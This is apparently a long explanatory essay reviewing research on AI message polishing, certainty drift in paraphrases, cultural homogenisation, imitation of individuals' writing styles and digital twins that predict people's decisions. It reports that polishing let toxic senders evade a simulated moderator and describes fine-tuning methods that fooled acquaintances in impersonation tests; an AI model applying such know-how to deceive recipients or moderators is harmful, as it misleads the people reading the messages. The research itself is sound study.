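Many people ask for polish because they don't want the recipient to see how they feel. The worker might type an angry reply, regret it, and ask a chatbot to make it civil. Like the private annoyance in the worker's longer prompt, this anger isn't part of what the worker means to tell Priya. A version that hides the anger is more faithful to that meaning than the original, although MEZZO would count the missing anger as a loss.

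MEZZO can't distinguish wanted losses from unwanted ones because it uses human ratings of the original message as the standard. The people who wrote those messages hadn't asked for polishing, so nobody knows which feelings they would have kept. The request to keep the exact tone avoids this problem because it makes clear that the sender wants the tone preserved. Even with that request, Llama lost 36% of the toxicity signal.

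The objection is also stronger for anger than for emphasis. A worker who wants to hide their annoyance may still want Priya to ask Tom today. Capitals and exclamation marks can express both annoyance and urgency, so a model that deletes them all removes the urgency along with the annoyance. Chen and Chen didn't measure urgency, so their results don't show how often this happens.

Hiding hostility can also benefit the sender at the recipient's expense. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator who ranks messages by toxicity when half the senders have polished theirs with Llama. Among the most toxic tenth of senders, the moderator caught 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished.

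A softer message may also get better results. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game called HR Simulator, in which players write emails as a human resources officer. In one scenario, they must refuse a new employee's request for a private office without making him less keen on the job. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the employee and then judges whether the email achieved its goal. The researchers collected more than 600 emails, some written by people, some by models, and some drafted by people and rewritten by a model.

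People's emails passed 23.5% of the time. Emails that the two best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, wrote alone passed 48% and 54% of the time. The models' rewrites were more formal and empathetic than people's drafts, and in most cases more successful. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each passed 40% of the time when they wrote alone, but nearly 100% when they rewrote a person's draft. Starting from a human draft didn't always help a model, though. The benefit depended on the scenario and on which model judged the emails.

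A model played every recipient and judged every email, so these results don't show how human recipients would react. Writing longer emails also helped the models. When Nguyen and colleagues made them write emails as short as people's, Kimi K2's pass rate fell to 30% and Qwen 3's to 14%. They compare these rates with a human pass rate of 6%, but report 23.5% in their main results. If the higher figure is right, Qwen 3 did worse than people when its emails were as short as theirs.

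A pass also means only that the email achieved the goal the game had set, which corresponds to the purpose layer of an intention. The email may still fail to say what the player meant. One player told an employee that the company was "very rigid" and made no exceptions to its office policy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite opened by congratulating him on his newborn son and acknowledging how hard it is to balance work and family. He might reasonably take this as a sign that the company would be flexible. (Some players wrote curt emails out of annoyance at repeated failures, so it's hard to know how seriously they meant them.)

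Some senders need to sound cold. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a customer whose complaint will get through a company's bureaucracy only if it is strongly worded. When they told a Qwen 3 model to rewrite emails with as little empathy and formality as possible, it couldn't do so until they showed it blunt emails written by people. A sender who wants a cold message may therefore have to show the model an example.

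### From "might" to "is"

Polishing can also change how certain a sender sounds about a fact. If Priya reads in a colleague's polished message that Tom "is free", she may stop looking for cover, and she'll blame the colleague if Tom turns out to be busy.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how common such changes are by having five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and judged whether one sounded more certain.

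In simple paraphrases of the scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of the sentences changed in certainty, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-8B and a small Gemini model raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, but Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the radiology reports.

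Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences, 20% became more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Something similar could happen to a message that the sender's chatbot polishes, the recipient's mail program summarises, and another chatbot rewords for a colleague. But for the scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

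When Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original certainty, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often. But 40.1% of the scientific paraphrases still changed in certainty, compared with 50.6% without the instructions.

Misjudgements may account for some of that 40%. People who compared a sample of the same sentences agreed only weakly about which was more certain, although GPT-5.4-mini matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did. The shift towards certainty is more reliable than the 40% figure, because random misjudgements would go in both directions.

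*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found a stronger shift towards certainty in longer medical texts. Three models summarised 1,200 clinical documents for doctors and rewrote them in plain language for patients. Of the findings the models kept, only 34% to 46% retained their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% became definite, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements helped more with summaries than with rewrites for patients, but even the best result preserved the original level of certainty only 62.5% of the time.

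The models' failure to recognise hedges is at most part of the explanation. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. Their headline figures also include firm denials as well as hedges. Denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia" made up about 35% of the phrases they tracked.

Despite the tilt towards certainty, the warm draft added a hedge when it turned the worker's "I can't" into "it doesn't look like I'll be able to". That hedge is there for politeness, like the thanks. The "might" in "Tom might be free" shows Priya how much the worker knows, and a model can drop it when tidying the sentence. A sender should therefore check statements of fact for missing hedges and refusals for added ones.

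### Politeness and detail from other cultures

Some wording that a polisher treats as clumsy is normal in another variety of English. An office worker in India might write "Kindly do the needful", meaning "please do what is necessary", and "kindly" can show respect for someone senior. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 1,490 texts, mostly in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, with an American comparison group. When asked to make the texts more professional and grammatical, the models removed 71.5% of the regional markers of politeness and social position, compared with 37.1% of the regional vocabulary.

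The models removed 53% of the regional markers. The paper's summary gives a much lower overall loss of about 10%, but that is an average over texts, probably including many that had no regional marker to lose. Asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29%.

Navneet and colleagues didn't ask speakers of these varieties whether the edited texts still said what they meant. Changing "do the needful" to "please complete the task" might make a message clearer to a client in Ohio, but it might make the sender seem less respectful to a manager in Delhi.

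Writing suggestions can also lead senders to leave out detail as they write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

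One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who accepted many suggestions, still mentioned lamps and fireworks but wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". A participant writing about biryani without suggestions named the Malabar style and its nutmeg, while one with suggestions praised "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so those who used suggestions may never have planned to include such details.

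The group results are stronger evidence because suggestions were assigned at random. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with suggestions. A simple classifier identified an essay's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails to the boss, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian" for writers who had suggestions. The email task didn't involve food or festivals, so the suggestions must have affected more than the choice of cultural references.

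A draft can also move an American's email towards Japanese conventions. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 175 employees in Japan and the United States write three emails to a boss in their own language. Participants wrote the first unaided, then edited a direct draft and an indirect one full of apologies and polite requests. The researchers counted signs of indirectness and deference per 100 words. Compared with their unaided emails, Japanese participants used 3.70 fewer of these signs with the direct draft, and Americans used 4.90 more with the indirect one. Drafts that suited each group's conventions changed the count by only 0.23 for Japanese participants and 0.53 for Americans.

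Much of this difference follows from how little people edited. On average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the further a draft was from someone's usual style, the further it was bound to move them from it. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts that differed most in style, so ordinary drafts would probably cause smaller changes. But participants could rewrite as much as they liked, and they confirmed they were ready to send each email to their boss.

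## When a model can imitate a person's writing style

A draft in the sender's own style, meaning their distinctive habits of wording, rhythm and punctuation, would leave the sender less to correct. Suppose the worker pastes five old texts into a chatbot and asks for a reply to Priya in the same style. In those texts, the worker might leave the apostrophe out of "cant", put the bad news first and end with a suggestion. A model that picked up these habits would drop the effusive thanks it writes by default.

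It is hard to tell whether a model has picked them up, because people's messages differ in subject as well as style.

### How researchers measure style

In authorship attribution, researchers train a classifier on texts by a group of known writers, then use it to identify who wrote a new text. A chatbot's imitation counts as a success if the classifier attributes it to the person being imitated. But a classifier can also identify people by their subjects. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models write news articles from a summary of the content, without showing them any journalist's work. Out of 50 journalists, the right one was still among the classifier's top five candidates 84% to 88% of the time, probably because journalists tend to cover the same subjects repeatedly.

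Authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts. One common method uses a style embedding. It works like the embeddings that Abdulhai and colleagues used to compare the content of essays, except that its training pushes texts by one author towards similar numbers even when their topics differ. The usual measure of how far apart two embeddings u and v are is the cosine distance:

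d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For example, if one text had the embedding (1, 0) and another had (0.8, 0.6), the distance would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. (Real embeddings contain many more numbers.)

Researchers then need a threshold distance below which two texts count as the work of one author. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) sets this threshold using Amazon product reviews and an embedding called LUAR. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.2648, so the pair in the example would count as one person's work.

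A short distance doesn't prove that a model has imitated someone's style, since copying whole sentences also shortens it. LUAR was trained on people's Reddit posts, so a long distance may mean either that a chatbot's text lacks the worker's habits or that it has too many of the chatbot's own.

Topic can also affect verification, so some researchers hide the topic. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels before running three of their six tests. "Can't take the Friday shift" would become something like "Can't VERB the NOUN NOUN". This stops a test from relying on the topic, but it also removes the writer's favourite words and leaves very little of a short text.

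A language model can also judge the imitations, but its results can be misleading. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had one model list five traits of a blogger's style and check whether new texts showed them. Texts that another model had written from a description of the blogger's style showed 54% of the traits, while the blogger's own posts showed 43%. The description and the checklist both came from asking a model what stood out in the blogger's writing, so the score mostly reflects how well the writing model followed its description. Across 1,000 texts, this score was almost uncorrelated with LUAR's (0.013).

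The most relevant judges of a message to Priya are people who know the sender, but they aren't very reliable either. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had ten groups of three friends play a text-only game in which one friend tried to tell which of the other two was the real target and which was impersonating them. The guesser was right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from chance. Those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average. The players said they had looked at vocabulary, typos and emoji, but also at personality and facts, such as whether someone knew a lot about football.

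### Five samples from ordinary writers

Wang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on texts by 400 people: emails by 150 employees of the energy company Enron, posts by 100 bloggers and 100 Reddit users, and articles by the 50 journalists. In each test, a model received five texts by one writer and a summary of a sixth, then wrote its own version of that sixth text. A verifier compared this version with the real one. For comparison, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

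| Genre | Judged same author, with five samples | Judged same author, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The email result is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because a model that had never seen the sender's writing passed 85% of the time, and adding samples raised that by only about 11 percentage points. One email was written from a summary of the other, so the two always had the same content, and the names and business they shared could have led the verifier to attribute them to the same author.

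Content can't explain everything, though, because the blog posts also matched their originals in content and seldom passed. A model's default style may be closer to office email than to a personal blog. If so, an employee who already writes like a chatbot will be easy to "imitate", and the writing samples will contribute little.

Zeng and Nini removed the advantage of shared content by having GPT-4o rewrite a text by an unrelated person in each target's style. They also used Enron emails, along with text messages and tweets. Their six verification methods rejected most of the imitations in all three genres. The rejections were least confident for email and most confident for tweets, so email again looked easier to imitate, but the imitations succeeded far less often than Wang and colleagues' near-perfect figures suggest.

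More elaborate prompts didn't consistently do better than a single sentence asking for a rewrite in the style of the sample. In one version, GPT-4o first wrote itself a checklist of the target's habits. In another, it drew up three plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts from the winning plan and voted again.

GPT-4o's imitations may have failed partly because their wording was too varied. Zeng and Nini measured the type–token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "Cant do fri, cant do sat" contains six words but only four different ones, so its ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. "Can't do Friday, unable to manage Saturday" never repeats a word, so its ratio is 1. In every genre, the imitations had higher ratios than the writing of the people being imitated. People are recognisable partly because they reuse their favourite phrases, and a model that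 keeps varying its wording doesn't reproduce that habit.

Sawant found that the gap can be large. He had Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B write as 50 different bloggers and used LUAR to measure similarity, where a higher score means a closer match.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A blogger's posts with more posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by two random bloggers | 0.626 |
| A blogger's posts with imitations based on five samples | 0.508 |
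| A blogger's posts with texts written without samples | 0.484 |

By this measure, the imitations resembled their targets less than a random stranger's posts did. But when Sawant compared the model's texts with one another, two imitations of the same blogger were more alike than two imitations of different bloggers about 92% of the time. So the samples did change how the model wrote for each blogger, but the changes were small compared with the difference between its writing and a person's.

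### Copying the samples

Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models in December 2025 and January 2026. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they chose the 100 whose writing was most consistent from one review to the next. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a review of a product in a category the samples didn't cover. One prompt only asked the model to learn the style. The other listed features to match, such as rhythm and vocabulary, and forbade copying sentences or phrases.

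| Writer | Judged same author | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt | Sentences copied exactly, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| The reviewers themselves | – | 58 | 58 |

The reviewers' figure comes from comparing three reviews by each person with three others by the same person. Gemini produced 200 reviews under each prompt, so it copied three or four sentences per review. It reused far more than the reviewers did, even though the comparison of the reviewers' own texts covered more writing.

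Some of the copying involved small changes. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers" and kept the rest.

A model that copies like this can make a message false. If one of the worker's samples contains "done 6 already", and the model reuses the sentence next month, Priya will get a reason that was true of an earlier week. The worker might not notice, because the sentence sounds like something they would write.

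The other five models reused fewer sentences than the reviewers did. This fits Zeng and Nini's finding that models vary their wording too much. A good imitation of the worker would repeat "cant do" about as often as the worker does. That frequency is hard for a model to judge from three samples, and repeating the phrase may conflict with an instruction not to copy.

Even within this unusually consistent group, the more a person's reviews varied, the less closely the imitations matched them. The rank correlation was 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.38 and 0.51 for four of the other models. For DeepSeek it was 0.23 to 0.24, which was not statistically significant.

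Part of this relationship may be built into the measurement, because Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR for both consistency and success. Suppose each embedding has length 1, and c is the average of the sample embeddings x₁, x₂ and so on. The average distance from a new text g to the samples is then

average d(g, xᵢ) = ½|g − c|² + average of ½|xᵢ − c|².

The last term depends only on how scattered the samples are, and it raises the average distance to every new text, however good the imitation. Still, it makes sense that a person who writes the same way every time would be easier to imitate from three examples.

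Reviewers whose style was far from everyone else's were not consistently easier or harder to imitate. A worker with unusual writing habits therefore has no particular reason to expect a better imitation, unless those habits appear in nearly every message.

### From describing a style to training on it

The least a sender can give a model is a description of their style, such as "short, blunt and friendly". Sawant automated this by having a model read up to ten of a blogger's posts and write a profile of their tone, vocabulary and sentence structure. Texts based on the profile alone scored 0.502 for similarity, compared with 0.508 for texts based on five samples. Adding measurements of the blogger's style and examples of other bloggers' writing to avoid gave 0.494. These differences are too small to show that any method is better than the others.

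Giving a model more samples of a person's writing seems to help little. Wang and colleagues tried two, four, six, eight and ten, and the results barely changed.

GPT-5.4, a more recent model, also had trouble. *HyperStyler* (2026) compares it with a system built specifically to rewrite text in a given author's style. Human judges saw a rewritten text and the original and chose which was closer to the target author's style. They chose GPT-5.4's rewrite only 47% of the time, so by this test its rewriting did not help. They chose the specialised system's rewrite 61% of the time.

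Software can also search a sender's archive for messages related to the current conversation and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system like this for one of the paper's authors, using an archive of 434,085 messages from conversations on six platforms. For each reply, the system retrieved 50 passages and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro along with a description of the author's style, a personality profile and a short autobiography.

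The author's friends and colleagues then played the guessing game. They picked the system as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds against another friend impersonating him, and they picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds when he played against the system. Both results could easily be chance. Friends in the earlier rounds couldn't reliably recognise one another either, so the 7 successes are weak evidence that the system writes like the author.

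Fine-tuning, which means further training a model's parameters, takes the most effort. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model on people's text messages. These people's acquaintances and relatives then chatted for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation, and decided which it was. All the imitations in this table could also look up summaries of the person's past conversations.

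| Who was writing | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| OpenAI's o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The suspicious judges rejected the real person 29% of the time, so an acceptance rate of 71% is a more realistic target for a model than 100%. Llama did better than the prompted models despite being much smaller, and the computing cost less than $5. Shi and colleagues found that the prompted models were too polished and enthusiastic, even when they used the person's abbreviations and emoji.

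The comparison isn't entirely fair to prompting, because the prompts contained a single excerpt of 15 to 38 messages, far less of the person's writing than Llama had trained on. Fine-tuning also made the models sometimes change the subject or switch opinions in the middle of a conversation. Shi and colleagues suspect that this comes from real chats, in which people often react to events that don't appear in the text.

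*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with retrieval as ways to imitate one volunteer, using about ten years of messages. Seven of the volunteer's acquaintances ranked replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. They ranked a fine-tuned model's replies above those of a model that used retrieval in about 61% of comparisons, and a combination of the two methods did better than either alone. They still ranked the volunteer's real replies first most often.

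Five strangers who had read only a short profile of the volunteer ranked one of the imitations above the real replies. A model's imitation of the worker may therefore convince a new manager but still sound wrong to Priya.

Fine-tuning has produced its best results in imitating famous authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and writers from leading creative writing programmes to imitate authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie in passages of up to 450 words. Readers with the same training compared the passages without knowing which ones a model had written.

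Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the model's passage with probability p, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, readers chose their passages for style about 29% of the time (odds ratio 0.16). After the researchers fine-tuned a ChatGPT model on each author's complete works, readers chose its passages 74% of the time (odds ratio 8.16). The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

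The fine-tuned model beat other people who were imitating Atwood, not Atwood herself, and the judges were not her friends. Also, few senders have written several books. The imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on, but at the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues give, even the smallest collection must have contained nearly a million tokens (words or fragments of words). This result is therefore weak evidence about a sender with a few hundred texts, for whom Shi and colleagues' figures are a better guide.

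### Editing a draft into one's own style

A sender can also accept a generic draft and change the wording until it sounds right. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people on messages for which they considered personal style important, such as wedding vows and apologies. For some messages, participants listed the details they wanted to include and edited a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini. They wrote the others alone.

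Editing brought the drafts closer to each participant's own style, not just to human writing in general. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another replaced a sentence about a spirit of boundless generosity with "an amazing man". Even typos and unusual punctuation made the texts more like the participant's unaided writing.

By LUAR's measure, however, the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participant's own. Yet the participants rated the edited texts and the messages they had written alone as equally representative of their style. The correlation between their ratings and LUAR's scores was only 0.24.

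Participants may have missed traces of the model that a friend would notice, or LUAR may count features that nobody cares about. Baumler and colleagues didn't ask any readers, so they can't tell which is true. The measurement may also understate how well participants did, because it compared, for example, an edited apology with the same person's unaided writing on other tasks. The details were fictional, so no participant was apologising to a real person.

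### Which senders and samples give the best chance

Imitation is most likely to work when the writer is consistent and has a long archive, the genre has firm conventions, and the software fine-tunes a model on that archive. The worker's texts to Priya meet at most some of these conditions. They are informal, and a model given five of them in a prompt would probably pick up a few abbreviations and little else. None of these tests used a model newer than GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better, but prompted imitations by the models Gupta and Ishihara used still differed greatly from real writing.

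The choice of samples matters more than their number. When Wang and colleagues used samples on the same subject, the pass rate fell from 95% to 81% for emails and from 19% to 10% for blog posts. They suggest that samples on a single topic show too few of a writer's habits. A worker who pastes in five messages refusing shifts might therefore get a worse imitation than one who includes a joke, a complaint and a thank-you note. Samples on other subjects also give the model fewer old reasons for refusing a shift to copy into the new message.

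Samples that matched the length of the new text slightly raised the pass rates but made the texts match the writers less well on separate measures, which included vocabulary and sentence structure.

The samples should probably be the same kind of writing as the new message. They always were in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the results don't show whether a model can learn from work emails how someone texts a friend. Older samples may also be less useful. As Guo and colleagues added earlier years of the volunteer's messages, the imitations improved until the messages covered about eight years, then got slightly worse. The researchers measured this by counting words shared with the real replies, and people may not have noticed the difference.

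The prompt can also serve as a sample of the person's style. When Sawant gave a model the real first sentence of a blog post to work from, the judging model accepted 50% of the results as the blogger's work, even though the writing model had seen no other samples. It accepted 22% when the writing model worked from a neutral summary instead. The judging model may have accepted some results only because they reused the blogger's words. Baumler and colleagues found no sign that their drafts picked up style from the details participants typed, perhaps because short notes reveal less than a full sentence. But a worker who types "cant do fri sorry, done 6 already, try Tom?" and asks for light corrections has at least given the model the right words to keep.

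### The same style with a different meaning

Suppose a model learns the worker's style perfectly. It could then write either of these:

> cant do fri sorry, done 6 already. try Tom?

> cant do fri sorry, might manage sat tho. ask me thurs?

Both messages sound like the worker, but only one conveys what the worker means. The model can't determine which one from old writing samples, such as PersonaMail's saved anchors. Priya may also take "might manage sat" more seriously because it sounds like her colleague.

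A model can imitate how someone writes without correctly predicting what they think, as an example from Guo and colleagues shows. They asked the volunteer whether big or small cities were more appealing, and the volunteer chose big cities. The fine-tuned model replied that it was a tough question and that both had their appeal. On average, the acquaintances ranked this reply as more plausible than two replies that leaned towards big cities, both from models without fine-tuning. This is a single question and the differences in rank were small, but the fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer despite having trained on years of the volunteer's messages.

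Some senders don't want their usual style. If the worker turned to a chatbot because their texts tend to sound colder than they feel, a perfect imitation would also sound too cold.

Tests of style can discard the words that carry a message's meaning. The masking that Zeng and Nini used would turn both "I definitely can't come" and "I probably can't come" into "I ADVERB can't VERB". The two messages would get the same style score, though only the first is a firm refusal.

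## When a model can predict what a person would decide or argue

Suppose Priya writes back, "Could you do Sunday instead? I'd take your Tuesday." The worker pastes this into a chatbot and types "answer this for me". The worker's earlier prompts all contained the decision, so the model only had to work out how to express it. Because this prompt doesn't, the model has to choose between yes and no, and usually a reason too. Even if it imitates the worker's style perfectly, it could accept a shift the worker doesn't want.

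A chatbot can draft both answers and let the worker pick. An agent that answers email by itself has to settle on one.

### Agents that send their own replies

OpenAI launched agents of this kind, called Dots, in September 2026. On 2 December it opened them to people who pay $20 a month for ChatGPT, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. They had previously required a $100 plan. Depending on which accounts a user connects, a dot can browse the web, make purchases and send emails without waiting for a request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts, a task similar to dealing with Priya.

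Users may still get to read an email before an agent sends it. They choose what their dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the settings for connected apps in general. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT checks with the user before it reads anything or makes a change. Under "Allow all actions", it can act without further approval. The standard account-wide menu omits that option, though individual connected accounts may offer it. OpenAI also lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review.

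OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "a model built to understand what you mean" in a section heading. But the worker doesn't yet have an intention about Sunday for a model to understand. To answer Priya without asking the worker, an agent would have to predict what they would decide.

### Building and scoring a digital twin

Researchers have tested this kind of prediction with digital twins, which are models given data about one person and instructed to answer as that person would. Most twins need no special training. Researchers put the data into a prompt, ask a question the person has also answered, and compare the two answers.

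Park, Zou and colleagues built AI twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They have since rerun the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures here are from the rerun. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on current issues, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers. Participants also wrote a paragraph about themselves, filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again.

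The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. A twin scored a point only if it chose the same answer as the person. The researchers withheld the answers to the target questions and dropped questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, so that the model couldn't look up the answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Same answer as the person | Normalised accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
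|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Surveys | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

The last two columns are calculations from the paper's percentages. Normalised accuracy allows for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers:

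normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's agreement with their earlier answers

For interviews and surveys together, that gives 0.728/0.795, or about 0.92. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes lower figures from an earlier version of the study: 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 with surveys added and 0.74 for demographics alone.

Normalising makes weak predictions look better than they are. Giving everyone the most popular answer scores 0.75, even though this uses no information about the individual. The last column therefore shows how much of the gap between that score and people's own consistency each method closes. Demographics close almost none of it, while the interview and surveys together close two-thirds.

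A normalised score can also exceed 1. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A twin that always gives their usual answer will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. So a score near 1 doesn't mean that a twin predicts people's answers as well as they could themselves.

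The participants changed about one in five of their answers within two weeks. If a message depends on a question the sender would answer differently two weeks later, the sender may have no settled opinion for a draft to match.

### What the interviews added

Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they had a model reduce the interviews to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy was still 68.7%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from what people had said rather than how they said it. Old texts that teach a model the worker's style may do little to help it predict the worker's decisions unless they also record the worker's views.

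Participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews. For about four in ten, they said something from which the model could infer the answer. For example, a participant who mentioned being in school hadn't said whether they had a supervisor at work, but the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no job. For the other half or so, the interviews contained little relevant information.

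The twins were worse at predicting choices in economic games, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another. Personal data didn't improve these predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The earlier version of the study also found lower normalised accuracy in the games, at 0.66.

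Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or their reputation is at stake. The twins' choices were also closer to the ones that would earn the most money than people's choices were. Priya's request is more like these games than like an attitude survey, because the worker must weigh a day off against a favour to someone they like. An agent might judge the swap by the hours and miss that the worker would say yes to help Priya.

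### A test in which personal data hardly helped

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a much less favourable result. Each person's digital twin had access to that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

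| Information given to the twin | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference of 0.002 between the top two accuracies was not statistically significant. A twin given hundreds of someone's answers was no more accurate than one given only 14 facts about them, such as their age, religion and income.

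These accuracies aren't comparable with the percentages from Park and colleagues, because Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If the person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. It would score 0 if only exact matches counted. Partial credit also rewards answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, a twin that always chose 4 would score about 0.71 without using any personal data. This leaves little room for personal data to visibly improve the score.

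The correlation is a better test of whether twins reflect differences between people, because it measures whether the people who gave high answers to a question have twins that also gave high answers. Personal data raised the correlation, but at 0.197 it is still weak.

Park and colleagues originally reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that it compared each person with their twin across many questions. If nearly everyone likes holidays and dislikes queues, a twin that gives those answers for everybody will produce answers that correlate strongly with each person's, but they won't show who minds queues the most. Peng and colleagues instead compared different people's answers to the same question.

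Scoring can't fully explain the difference, because each team compared its detailed twins with demographic ones under its own scoring rule, and only Park and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy. The questions probably explain much of it. A life story often touches on work, family, religion and politics, which the General Social Survey also covers. Peng and colleagues asked for reactions to new material, and more than half of their 500 earlier questions came from personality tests, which might show that the worker is conscientious but not whether they would work this Sunday.

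Claude Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model Peng and colleagues could have used in 2025. But the 2024 version of the interview study also used an older model, and according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the interview in that version improved normalised accuracy by roughly 15 points over demographics. A better model is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the two studies disagree.

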